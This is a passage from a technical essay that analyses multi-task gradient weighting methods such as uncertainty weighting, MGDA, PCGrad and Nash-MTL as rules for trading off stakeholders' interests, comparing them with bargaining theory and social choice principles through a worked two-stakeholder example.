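The learned noise level also includes more than noise, because the optimal s² equals the whole remaining loss. That includes any error the model makes because it is too small, has seen too little data or has moved toward another task's optimum. Kirchdorfer and colleagues demonstrated part of this by training a small network on a complex function with no noise in the data. The learned noise level should have been zero, but it was 0.817 with the smallest dataset and 0.173 with the largest.

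A stakeholder can therefore look noisy if their preferences are hard to learn, or if the model serves them badly because it already favors someone else, as happens to B in the running example. In both cases the method lowers the stakeholder's weight, which makes the model serve them even worse.

### Noise and disagreement

Something similar happens when a stakeholder is a group whose members disagree. Suppose half of B's group has its ideal at (10, 4) and the other half at (10, −4), while A's group is unanimous. The average loss of B's group is then B's old loss plus 8, wherever the model is. With equal fixed weights, the result is still x = 5. With uncertainty weighting, the run now ends at A's ideal from every starting point, even from (10, 0), the midpoint of B's group. B's group loses all influence over both parameters because its members disagree about the second, even though they agree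 about the first, which is the one they dispute with A.

The method would have given the same result if the extra 8 had come from careless answers by people who share one ideal, because it uses only the size of the loss, which would have been the same. Asking the same people again could distinguish the two cases, since careless answers vary from one occasion to the next, while real differences between people persist.

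Preference datasets often lack the information needed to tell why annotators disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies a dataset in which three annotators judged whether each online post was hateful or merely offensive. It acknowledges that a two-to-one split could reflect different values or one person misreading the post. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement can come from ambiguous texts, different interpretations and different values, as well as from error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotation responses express no real preference, and that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalizing models to them. Giving full weight to every disagreement would therefore also be a mistake.

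There is some evidence that discarding disagreement between raters loses useful information. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five ways of handling such disagreement. Training on all ratings lowered the model's toxicity score by 0.242, and training on average ratings lowered it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority votes and 0.039 with only the cases of full consensus. But toxicity is a single shared target, so these numbers don't measure whether the model served people with minority views better. Requiring consensus may also have left less data to train on.

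### Discounting uncertainty in preference training

Several recent methods for aligning language models also discount what is uncertain, though not with Kendall and colleagues' loss. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) multiplies the loss of each comparison by its estimated reliability, both for reward models and for DPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) treats uncertainty about a reward as observation noise and gives unreliable samples less influence. These methods weight individual examples rather than stakeholders, but they would still reduce a group's influence if its comparisons looked unreliable more often.

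*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closest to the problem described above, because it lowers rewards where human annotations vary. This is meant to stop a system from pursuing a high reward where people's judgments are unclear. Such caution is reasonable if the variance is error, but if it reflects a dispute over values, the system learns to give less weight to the outcomes that people disagree about.

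*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole objectives. A language model rates answers against ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination, and each rule gets less weight the more evenly its ratings spread over the scale. This raised accuracy on a safety benchmark from 85.5 percent with equal weights to 88.5 percent, with most of the gain coming from one of the benchmark's five tasks. The weighting is well justified here, because the rules with more evenly spread ratings were worse at predicting which answer people preferred. However, the test treats the human choice in each pair as correct, so it can't show whether a rule is unreliable or expresses a concern that the people choosing did not share.

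*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) weights each loss L in proportion to e raised to the power tL. A positive t emphasizes large losses, to protect badly served people, and a negative t suppresses them, to protect the model from bad data. When t = −1, a loss of 2 gets about a fifth of the weight of a loss of 0.4, almost exactly as under uncertainty weighting. A developer could use a negative t within each group, to discount careless answers, and a positive t across groups, to protect whichever is worst served, but the negative t would also discount each group's dissenting members.

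*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reverses uncertainty weighting. Its method gives more weight to rewards that lag behind, fluctuate or have stopped improving, and less to those already near their maximum. In tests on reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended alignment, it produced more balanced rewards and better performance than fixed weights and other adaptive methods. It carries the opposite risk of giving more weight to a reward that fluctuates because it is poorly measured.

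## MGDA: equal gains from the starting point

In the running example, uncertainty weighting left B worse off than it was under the untrained model. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) avoids this because its steps, if short enough, raise no task's loss. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) shows how to find a step that lowers every loss whenever one exists, and proves that repeating the procedure leads to a Pareto stationary point.

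*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) made the method practical for deep networks. Sener and Koltun point out that comparing two tradeoffs requires knowing the relative importance of the tasks. Engineers typically don't know this, so they aim only for Pareto optimality. But a training run has to stop at one tradeoff, so MGDA still selects among the tradeoffs that Sener and Koltun chose not to compare.

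### The shortest average of the gradients

The weighted averages of the gradients, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, form the convex hull of the gradients. With two gradients, the hull is the line segment between the tips of the two arrows, and with three it is usually a triangle. The MGDA direction d is the shortest vector in the hull, and the algorithm moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

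For two objectives, Sener and Koltun give a formula. A's weight is

λ = (g_B − g_A) · g_B / |g_A − g_B|²

and B's is 1 − λ. A negative result counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. At the start of the running example, the gradients are (2, 5) and (−8, 5), so λ = 80/100 = 0.8 and d = (0, 5). A's loss gets four times the weight of B's, although B's loss is three times as large.

With more objectives, Sener and Koltun start from equal weights. They find the objective that would gain least from the current average, shift weight toward it by the amount that shortens the average most, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

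This procedure suggests what MGDA maximizes. For a small step, the gain of objective i is approximately η times gᵢ · d. Let ℓ be the length of d, and suppose that some objective had gᵢ · d below ℓ². Shifting a small share t of the weight to that objective would change d into d + t(gᵢ − d), whose squared length is

ℓ² + 2t(gᵢ · d − ℓ²) + t²|gᵢ − d|².

For small t this would be less than ℓ², which is impossible because d is already the shortest vector in the hull. So gᵢ · d is at least ℓ² for every objective. The weighted average of these products is d · d = ℓ², so each product with a positive weight must equal ℓ². Every objective with a positive weight therefore gains the same amount, and the rest gain at least that much.

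No other step u of length ℓ or less has a larger smallest gain. Its smallest gain cannot exceed the average of its gains under MGDA's weights. That average is d · u, which is at most ℓ². So d solves the problem

maximize the smallest of g₁ · u, …, gₘ · u, subject to |u| ≤ ℓ.

*Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves the equal-gains property from the general conditions for an optimum. *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization* describes the rates of improvement as "often equal by construction." They can differ when an objective has zero weight. Suppose a third stakeholder, C, has an ideal at (2, −10). At (2, 5), C's gradient is (0, 15), and the shortest vector is still (0, 5). C gets no weight but gains three times as much from the step as A and B do, because C also wants the second parameter to shrink.

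Adding copies of a stakeholder doesn't change MGDA's update, just as it doesn't change the result of minimizing the largest loss. If a thousand more people shared B's ideal, their gradients would all equal B's and the hull would stay the same.

### Gains rather than levels

Ban and Ji associate MGDA with max-min fairness, a term from network engineering for giving the user with the lowest transmission rate as much as possible. In training, they replace the transmission rate with the rate at which a loss falls, so the worst-off task is the one making the least progress. The label is accurate if it refers to progress, but it is easy to misread, because a task making no progress may already have reached its lowest possible loss, whereas a network user with a rate of zero gets no service.

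In the running example, the shortest vector at any point (x, y) with x between 0 and 10 is (0, y). MGDA therefore moves the model straight down from (2, 5) and stops at (2, 0). A's loss falls from 14.5 to 2 and B's from 44.5 to 32, so each task gains 12.5, but B's final loss is sixteen times A's. Minimizing the plain sum instead leads to x = 5, where the two losses are equal.

The philosopher John Rawls judged social arrangements by how well the worst-off group fares under them. Applied to final losses, this concern leads to x = 5, because any smaller x leaves B with a larger loss and any larger x does the same to A. MGDA is closer to a rule from bargaining theory. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, characterized the rules that raise everyone's utility from the disagreement point in fixed proportions, as far as the available options allow. With equal proportions,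 the rule is the egalitarian bargaining solution. If the disagreement point is the untrained model, equal gains on the line between the ideals require

14.5 − x²/2 = 44.5 − (10 − x)²/2,

and the solution is x = 2. The two principles are easy to confuse because bargaining theorists often set everyone's disagreement utility to zero, which makes gains and levels the same.

The two principles also lead to different training runs. A Rawlsian algorithm could always follow the gradient of the largest loss. From (2, 5), it would move straight toward B's ideal until the losses were equal, raising A's loss from 14.5 to about 17.4. Both losses would then fall to 12.5. MGDA never raises A's loss, even temporarily.

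Under Kalai's solution, the parties can first settle a smaller problem with fewer options, then treat that agreement as the new disagreement point for the full problem, and the final outcome will be the same as if they had settled the full problem at once. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, describes this property as an axiom of step-by-step negotiations. Equal gains in each round add up to equal gains overall. This suits training because an MGDA run amounts to thousands of such rounds, so fairness in single steps can add up to the same kind of fairness in the result.

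The match with Kalai's solution is exact only if the steps are small, the final point is Pareto optimal, and every objective keeps a positive weight throughout. In the example, C's loss falls from 112.5 to 50, a gain five times as large as A's or B's. If C later came into conflict with the others, MGDA would divide further gains equally from that point on, and C would keep its lead.

In deep networks the match is even looser. Each task usually has some parameters of its own, which Sener and Koltun train by ordinary gradient descent, so MGDA equalizes only the gains from the shared parameters. Their faster version computes the weights from gradients with respect to the features that the shared layers produce. This takes one backward pass instead of one per task, but the weights then equalize the gains from small changes to the features, not from the changes that training actually makes to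 the parameters.

Equal gains can look unfair when one party has more to gain. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) give an example from the 2018 American Community Survey in North Dakota, where a single model predicts the income of white and non-white workers from their age. Compared with a baseline that always predicts the average, predictions for non-white workers can improve about ten times as much as predictions for white workers. Equal reductions in error would therefore achieve nearly all the possible improvement for white workers and serve non-white workers poorly. The problem is milder in the running example, where a gain of 12.5 is 86 percent of what A could gain and 28 percent of what B could.

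Han and colleagues propose maximizing the smallest *fraction* of the possible improvement, which is another classical rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In North Dakota, both groups then get 57 percent. Minimizing the largest regret, that is, the largest gap between a group's error and the best it could have had, gives non-white workers 82 percent and leaves white workers worse off than the baseline. Applied to A and B, the principles give these results:

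| Principle | x | Losses of A and B | Gains of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains (Kalai, MGDA) | 2 | 2 and 32 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
| Equal fractions of the possible gain | 3.6 | 6.6 and 20.3 | 7.9 and 24.2 |
| Smallest possible worst loss (Rawls) | 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 2 and 32 |

Fractions don't depend on the units of the losses. However, Rachmilevitch's results imply that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks the step-by-step property, so an algorithm that applied it afresh at every step could end at unequal fractions. A developer who wants equal fractions has to keep using the original baseline throughout the run.

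Equal gains are also only as fair as the starting point from which the developer measures them. For example, a run from (8, 5) would end at x = 8 and leave A with a loss of 32.

### Why small gradients get large weights

When two gradients are perpendicular, the two-objective formula makes each weight inversely proportional to the squared length of its gradient. An objective whose gradient is a tenth as long as the other's gets a hundred times the weight. This is because MGDA gives both objectives the same gain, and an objective with a shallow slope gains little unless the step points mostly in the direction that improves it.

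In the running example, this favors the better-off task, because the squared length of each gradient is twice the loss. At (2, 4), halfway through a run from (2, 8) and early in the run from (2, 5), the gradients are perpendicular and the losses are 10 and 40. MGDA weights A's loss four times as heavily as B's there, as uncertainty weighting would. MGDA then keeps the ratio at four to one all the way to (2, 0), where uncertainty weighting would make it sixteen to one and keep moving toward A's ideal.

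An objective with a small gradient may still have a high loss. Hu and colleagues test MGDA and related methods on a standard problem whose losses have the form 1 − exp(−r²), where r is the distance from an objective's ideal. Such a loss is flat both near the ideal and far from it. At r = 2 the loss is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and the gradient has a length of about 0.073. At r = 0.037 the gradient has about the same length, but the loss is only about 0.001. In the first case, an egalitarian who cares about levels would welcome the extra weight MGDA gives to the small gradient. In the second, the loss is already so low that the extra weight is hardly needed. A developer can distinguish the two cases by looking at the loss, but not from the gradient alone.

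The gradient may also be small only because of the units. In a two-task illustration by Ban and Ji, one loss has a larger scale than the other, and max-min fairness leads to points where the small-scale loss is lower. Doubling B's loss in the running example moves MGDA's result from x = 2 to about x = 1.3, away from B, whereas the same change moved the plain sum toward B. The gains are still equal in the new units, at about 13.6 each. In the old units B gains only 6.8, half as much as A, so the change replaces the egalitarian solution with another member of Kalai's proportional family.

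One remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length before finding the shortest average, as the language-model method GAPO does. Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that this treats converged and unconverged objectives alike, and their method, MGDA-Decoupled, scales gradients by the losses instead.

### How one satisfied party can stop the training

In the most extreme case, one objective's gradient is zero. The hull then contains the zero vector, which is the shortest possible, so MGDA puts all the weight on the satisfied objective and the step has zero length. This happens no matter how badly the other parties are doing or how many of them there are.

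Stopping is defensible if the model is at A's ideal in the running example, because any move toward B would raise A's loss. But suppose that A's loss is zero anywhere within 3 units of A's ideal, and that the model is at (0, 2). A's gradient is then zero, and B's loss is 52. Moving the model to (3, 0) would cut B's loss to 24.5 and leave A's at zero. MGDA stays at (0, 2) because the point is Pareto stationary, although it is not Pareto optimal. Minimizing a weighted sum with any positive weight on B would move the model.

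The standard egalitarian fix for this is leximin, which Han and colleagues describe for their own criterion. Among all options that maximize the smallest gain, leximin chooses the one that maximizes the second smallest, and so on. At (0, 2), no small step affects A, so the choice would depend on B's gain and training would continue. But leximin helps only with exact ties. If A still has a tiny gradient that conflicts with B's, both keep a positive weight, and B can gain no more from the step than A, which gains almost nothing.

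Nearly satisfied objectives therefore slow training even when they don't stop it. Every gradient belongs to the hull, so the MGDA step is never longer than the shortest gradient. This may be one reason the method does badly with many tasks, since one nearly finished task shortens the step for all of them. When Ban and Ji compared 12 methods on the 40 face attributes of CelebA, MGDA came last, with an average performance drop of 14.85 percent relative to separate models, against 4.15 percent for equal weights. On 11 molecular properties it did better than equal weights, with a drop of 120.5 percent against 177.6 percent. These figures are averages across tasks, which MGDA does not try to improve, and the comparison did not test whether short steps caused MGDA's drops.

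*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) gives up equal treatment because methods such as MGDA can stop where the gradients cancel, even though none of them is zero. Its method follows the gradient of one primary objective, such as accuracy, as closely as it can while guaranteeing each secondary objective a chosen fraction of the progress that its own gradient would bring. When a secondary objective has no progress left to make, its guarantee requires nothing, so it cannot block the others. This suits a network that should be accurate first and compact second. If the objectives belonged to different people, someone would have to justify putting one person's objective first. The method's direction also vanishes only where every objective's gradient is zero, and A and B have no such point in common.

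### Limiting each party's weight

A participant can also stop the training deliberately. Hu and colleagues studied this in federated learning, where several clients keep their data to themselves and send only gradients to a central server. They gave each of ten clients 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a client's share could lack some classes. In every round, an attacker picked one client at random, reversed its gradient, added a little noise and sent in the result.

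A client's gradient and its exact reverse average to zero, so MGDA gave each a weight of nearly one half. The other nine clients therefore had almost no influence, and the model hardly changed. This was correct by MGDA's own standard, because no step can help both a client and its exact opponent. After 1,000 passes through the data, the average accuracy across clients was 21.1 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for a baseline without an attacker.

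Capped MGDA also looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients, but no weight may exceed a limit C. With C = 0.1, accuracy under attack rose to 51.5 percent. Smaller caps consistently did better than larger ones. Searching within the limit worked better than computing MGDA's weights first and then cutting them down to the limit. Without an attacker, the capped and uncapped versions performed about equally.

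Hu and colleagues derive the cap from conditional value at risk, a measure that averages the worst outcomes instead of using only the single worst. If the cap C is 1/k, the method maximizes the average of the k smallest gains, again with a penalty on the length of the step. For gains of 1, 3 and 8, that average is 1 when C is 1 (the smallest gain alone), 2 when C is 1/2 (the two smallest) and 4 when C is 1/3 (all three). Lowering the cap gradually moves the rule from egalitarian to utilitarian.

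In the running example, a cap of 0.7 keeps A's weight below its usual 0.8, and the run ends at x = 3 with gains of 10 for A and 20 for B. A cap of 0.5 forces equal weights, and the run ends at x = 5. Even with the cap at 0.7, A's loss rises slightly near the end of the run, from about 4.3 to 4.5. Hu and colleagues likewise found that capped steps can conflict with some clients' gradients, and that the conflicts get worse as the cap gets smaller.

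A cap of 0.1 makes the rule nearly utilitarian. With ten clients and one attacker there are eleven gradients, so weights of at most 0.1 must be almost equal, and the rule averages the ten smallest gains out of eleven. The reported accuracies under attack don't include the plain average, so they don't show whether the small egalitarian element left at C = 0.1 helped. But they give a strong reason not to use the minimum without a cap when participants might be malicious.

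Honest participants can also have opposite gradients, as A and B do everywhere on the line between their ideals, and the cap limits them just as it limits an attacker. The cap also makes the result depend on how many people share each ideal. Suppose nine people share B's ideal and only one has A's. Plain MGDA still ends at x = 2. A cap of 0.2 limits A to a fifth of the weight, so the run ends at x = 8, where A's loss is 32, more than twice what it was before training.

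## PCGrad: a sum with a partial rule against harm

A cap on MGDA's weights keeps one party from blocking everyone else, but it also allows steps that harm that party. PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) instead starts with the plain sum of the gradients and removes some of the harm the sum would do.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) designed PCGrad to achieve high average performance across tasks, not as a fairness rule. They acknowledge that conflict between gradients doesn't prevent this by itself, since the sum of the gradients is already the right direction for lowering the total loss. They argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is much longer than the other and the losses curve sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the dominant task improve less, and the other task deteriorate more,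 than their gradients predict. They prove that with enough conflict, enough curvature and a large enough step, one PCGrad update leaves the total loss no higher than an ordinary update would.

### From projections to weights

Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every objective.
2. Copy one objective's gradient and go through the other objectives in random order.
3. If the copy has a negative inner product with another objective's gradient, subtract the part of the copy that lies along that gradient. The copy is then at a right angle to it. If there is no conflict, leave the copy as it is.
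4. Repeat this for every objective and add up the copies.

With two conflicting gradients, the modified copy of g₁ is

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂.

The inner product is negative, so the subtraction actually adds a positive multiple of g₂. The copy of g₂ gains a multiple of g₁ in the same way, and the sum of the two copies is

d = (1 + |g₁ · g₂| / |g₁|²) g₁ + (1 + |g₁ · g₂| / |g₂|²) g₂.

When the gradients don't conflict, both weights are 1. Conflict raises both weights but raises the shorter gradient's weight more, because each increase is divided by the squared length of its own gradient.

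At (4, 2) in the running example, A's gradient is (4, 2), B's is (−6, 2) and their inner product is −20. The squared lengths are 20 and 40, so A's weight is 2 and B's is 1.5. This gives d = (−1, 7). For a small step size η, A gains about 10η and B about 20η. With the plain sum, B would also gain about 20η, but A would gain nothing.

In general, objective i gains about η|gᵢ|² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A step along gᵢ alone would gain η|gᵢ|². Conflict therefore reduces both gains by the same fraction, which is half at (4, 2) and the whole gain when the gradients are opposite. Neither gain is negative, so with two objectives and short steps PCGrad harms neither objective.

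### Where a run with two objectives stops

Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size η, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops where the two gradients point in opposite directions. When the gradients conflict, each step lowers the total loss by at least ½η sin²φ |g₁ + g₂|², which is positive unless one of those two conditions holds.

This guarantees little about the final compromise when stakeholders disagree. The gradients of A and B are opposite at every point on the line between their ideals, and the minimum of the sum is only one of those points. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) therefore restates the theorem as convergence to a Pareto stationary point.

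From (2, 5), the run first follows the plain sum, heading straight for (5, 0). The gradients begin to conflict at about (2.4, 4.3), where the losses are 12.1 for A and 37.9 for B. The squared length of each gradient is twice the loss, so by the formula for the gains, both losses shrink by the same percentage at every step from there and their ratio stays fixed. The run therefore ends at x ≈ 3.6, the only point on the line with that ratio.

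PCGrad is more protective of A here than a rule against harm requires. Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe a rule called DualProj, which uses the average gradient as long as it harms nobody and otherwise the closest harmless direction. This is a more literal version of "maximize the sum, but harm no one," and it ends closer to the utilitarian result:

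| Rule | x | Losses of A and B | Gains of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 2 | 2 and 32 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
| PCGrad | 3.6 | 6.5 and 20.4 | 8.0 and 24.1 |
| DualProj | 4.3 | 9.2 and 16.3 | 5.3 and 28.2 |
| Plain sum | 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 2 and 32 |

PCGrad's result is nearly the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its possible gain. But the match depends on the shape of these losses. A stakeholder whose loss is high but almost flat has a short gradient, so it would gain very little from each step.

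Yu and colleagues argue that real runs are unlikely to get stuck where the gradients are opposite, because training estimates gradients from small samples of data and the estimates are rarely exactly opposite. In the running example, independent noise of equal size in the two gradients does make the model drift along the line toward x = 5. This drift lowers the total loss but raises A's loss, so the guarantee against harm holds only for exact gradients.

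### Unanimity and the status quo

With two objectives, PCGrad is utilitarian when their interests agree. When they conflict, it takes only steps that both could accept, which resembles a unanimity rule. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed such a rule for public spending in 1896. Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell* that parliament would vote on each project together with the taxes to pay for it. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost leaves everyone better off. Wicksell concluded that a project is not worth doing if no such division can win unanimous support.

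The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that any weaker rule lets some people harm others without compensating them. They still expect people to accept weaker rules for many decisions, because getting everyone in a large group to agree takes a lot of time and effort.

Their argument relies on compensation. In their example, the neighbors of a smoky factory pay taxes that subsidize its owners for installing cleaner equipment, so both sides can agree to the change. Training has no such payments, because a training step can only change the model. Moving from x = 3.6 to x = 5 would lower B's loss by 7.9 and raise A's by 6.0. A veto blocks this move, even though both tasks might end up better off if some of B's gain could be transferred to A.

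Unanimity also favors the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, discuss two versions of this objection: the existing arrangement needs less support than any alternative, and the people who like it can impose it on everyone else. They reply that critics must supply another standard of legitimacy, and that Buchanan doubted any standard existed independent of agreement. This reply is less persuasive for a training run, since the stakeholders never agreed to the initial model and an engineer could easily have started from another.

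Wicksell thought that consent produces justice only if the initial distribution is just. In *The Impossible Unanimity*, Filoso (2026) points out that a unanimity rule can never authorize correcting an unjust distribution, because the correction would impose losses on the rich. PCGrad likewise leaves the initial inequality in the running example almost unchanged, with B's loss about three times A's at both the start and the end.

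The status quo also moves during training, because PCGrad measures harm from the current model. Equal losses at x = 5 would leave both stakeholders better off than at the start, so a veto measured from the initial model would allow that result. But by the time PCGrad reaches the line, A's loss is already well below 12.5, and later steps protect the gains A has made.

### Harm with three or more objectives

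Wicksell was willing to accept approximate unanimity, partly because a small minority could otherwise block everything. PCGrad's protection also becomes partial with more than two objectives, but nobody sets a threshold for it. After PCGrad makes a copy of one gradient perpendicular to a second gradient, removing the copy's conflict with a third can bring back its conflict with the second.

Quinton and Rey give an example with the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). No step other than zero avoids harming somebody. PCGrad nevertheless takes one of four steps, depending on the random order:

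| PCGrad's direction d | Gains of the three objectives (times η) |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6 |
| (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4, −0.2 and 0 |
| (0.8, −0.2) | 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 |

The average of the four directions is (0.6, 0), which points the same way as the plain sum, (0.5, 0), but is a fifth longer. So on average the projections do not protect the third objective. PCGrad can harm an objective even when some step would help all of them. If each gradient also had a component of 0.1 in a third dimension, moving along that dimension would lower all three losses, but PCGrad would still harm one of the objectives whatever the order.

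Yu and colleagues randomize the order so that PCGrad treats all objectives alike in expectation. On 50 simulated robot tasks, a random order did significantly better than a fixed one. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* suggests that, because the order matters, removing the "conflicting" part of each gradient may not always be right. As a fairness procedure, the random order is a lottery that determines which objectives are protected at each step.

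Quinton and Rey propose that a rule for combining gradients should have three properties. It should be non-conflicting, meaning that the update has no negative inner product with any objective's gradient. It should be linear under scaling, so that each gradient contributes in proportion to its length. It should also be weighted, meaning that the update is a weighted sum of the gradients, so no part of it lies in a direction that affects none of the losses. Of the 11 methods they examine, only their own, UPGrad, has all three for any number of objectives.

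| Rule | Non-conflicting | Linear under scaling | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | Yes | Yes |
| MGDA | Yes | No | Yes |
| PCGrad | Only with one or two objectives | Yes | Yes |
| DualProj | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash-MTL | Yes | No | Yes |
| UPGrad | Yes | Yes | Yes |

UPGrad replaces each gradient with the closest vector that conflicts with none of the original gradients, then averages the results. It accounts for all the other gradients at once, whereas PCGrad does so one at a time. The average also conflicts with none of the original gradients, so a short enough step harms no objective. In the three-gradient example, UPGrad stops. With two objectives, its update is exactly half of PCGrad's, so it also ends at x ≈ 3.6 in the running example.

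Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad converges to the Pareto front for smooth convex losses, under some technical conditions. This is stronger than reaching a Pareto stationary point. Unlike MGDA, UPGrad doesn't stop when one task's gradient is zero, because a zero gradient doesn't conflict with any other gradient. For non-convex losses, Hu and colleagues show that a rule still approaches Pareto stationarity if its updates are non-conflicting weighted averages of the gradients.

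Quinton and Rey also tested the methods by treating every training image as a separate objective, with 32 images per step. On photographs of house numbers, UPGrad reached 69.7 percent accuracy, the plain average 69.6 percent and PCGrad 49.1 percent. On satellite images, UPGrad reached 73.0 percent, the plain average 68.5 percent and PCGrad 59.3 percent. On CIFAR-10, PCGrad matched UPGrad at 48.1 percent. Quinton and Rey attribute PCGrad's weaker results to its randomness and the conflicts it leaves in place. The training sets had only 1,024 images each, and average accuracy doesn't show how the worst-served images fared.

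Linearity under scaling is harder to defend for people than for tasks, because a stakeholder's influence then depends on the units of their loss. Doubling B's loss moves the result of PCGrad and UPGrad from x ≈ 3.6 to x ≈ 4.2. For PCGrad, adding a second person with B's ideal has the same effect, which a utilitarian would welcome. But A keeps a veto no matter how many people share B's ideal. With nine people at B's ideal, PCGrad ends at x ≈ 4.95, where A's loss is about 12.2, still below its initial 14.5. The plain sum would end at x = 9, where A's loss is 40.5.

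### No fixed exchange rate

If a step maximizes a smooth welfare function of the one-step gains, subject to a limit on its length, the relative weights of the gradients depend only on those gains. PCGrad's weights also depend on the angle between the gradients. If the gradients of A and B are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2, the gains are η and 4η, and the weights are equal. If the lengths are 1.25 and 2.5 and the cosine of the angle is −0.6, the gains are the same, but the weights are 2.2 for A and 1.3 for B.

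No smooth welfare function can produce both pairs of weights. When A gains 1 and B gains 4, the sum weights them equally, the product gives A four times B's weight, and the minimum counts only A. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* finds no clear optimization objective behind PCGrad's steps and notes that this makes PCGrad's convergence hard to analyze.

It also makes the result hard to justify to the people affected. If B asks why PCGrad stopped at x ≈ 3.6, the developer can only describe the training path, which started at (2, 5) and reached conflicting gradients at (2.4, 4.3). The equivalent fixed weights, about 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B, also depend on the path, since a run from (8, 5) would have reversed them.

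## Nash-MTL: the product of gains

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) derives the training step from a set of axioms for fair agreements, taken from bargaining theory. A developer who uses PCGrad, by contrast, cannot name a principle that explains where the model ended up.

### Nash's bargaining problem

In a bargaining problem, several parties have to agree on one outcome from a set. If they fail, each gets its utility at the disagreement point. The theory assumes that the achievable utilities form a closed, bounded and convex set, and that some outcome is better for everyone than disagreement. The mathematician John Nash proved in the early 1950s that, for two parties, exactly one rule satisfies four axioms:

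- **Pareto optimality.** No other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry.** Swapping the parties' names makes no difference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- **Invariance to affine transformations.** Changing the unit or the zero of one party's utility does not change the chosen outcome.

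The rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Later work extended the result to any number of parties.

For two parties, the proof starts by setting both disagreement utilities to zero and choosing units in which the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). Because the set of outcomes is convex, all of it must lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Otherwise, some outcome near (1, 1) would have a higher product. The set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set that fills the space below this line. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the parties must pick (1, 1) from the larger set, and by the third axiom they must also pick it from the original set. By the fourth axiom, returning to the original units doesn't change which outcome they pick.

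### A training step as a bargain

Navon and colleagues treat each objective as a party. The possible agreements are all steps d up to some maximum length, objective i's utility is its one-step gain gᵢ · d, and disagreement means leaving the model where it is. Nash's rule then maximizes the product of the one-step gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms,

log(g₁ · d) + … + log(gₘ · d).

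A longer step in the same direction raises every gain, so the best step has the maximum length. At the best step, the sum must rise fastest in the direction of d itself, since otherwise turning d slightly would raise it further. That direction of fastest rise is

g₁/(g₁ · d) + … + gₘ/(gₘ · d).

So d is a weighted sum of the gradients, and apart from a common factor each weight is αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · d). If G is the matrix whose columns are the gradients, then d = Gα, and the condition becomes

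GᵀGα = 1/α,

where 1/α means taking the reciprocal of every entry. In words, each objective's weight is one divided by what it gains from the joint step. The gain includes the help or harm from the other gradients, so an objective that the others help gets less weight of its own and one that they hinder gets more.

The resulting step is proportionally fair, meaning that switching to any other step of the same length would change the objectives' gains by percentages that average zero or less.

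The condition has no general closed-form solution, so Navon and colleagues approximate the solution by solving a sequence of convex problems. On a benchmark of molecular properties, one pass through the data took 6.76 minutes with Nash-MTL and 0.54 minutes with the plain sum of losses. Recomputing the weights only once every 50 steps cut Nash-MTL's time to 0.69 minutes but reduced performance somewhat.

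With suitable step sizes, Nash-MTL provably approaches a Pareto stationary point, and a Pareto optimal one if the losses are convex. The proof assumes that the gradients are linearly independent until the method reaches such a point, which rules out "degenerate edge cases such as two identical tasks." In social choice, it is ordinary for two people to want the same thing. Hu and colleagues show that convergence to Pareto stationarity does not need this assumption.

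A practical problem is that solving the condition always gives a step of length √m, where m is the number of objectives, even right next to a Pareto stationary point. Hu and colleagues excluded the plain version from an income-prediction experiment because it was unstable. Rescaling the weights to sum to one made training much smoother.

The limit on step length is also a modeling choice. *MOON* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures step length with a norm suited to the weight matrices of modern networks, which changes the task weights that a max-min rule assigns. Two developers can therefore apply the same welfare function to the same gradients and take different steps if they measure step length differently.

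### The axiom about units

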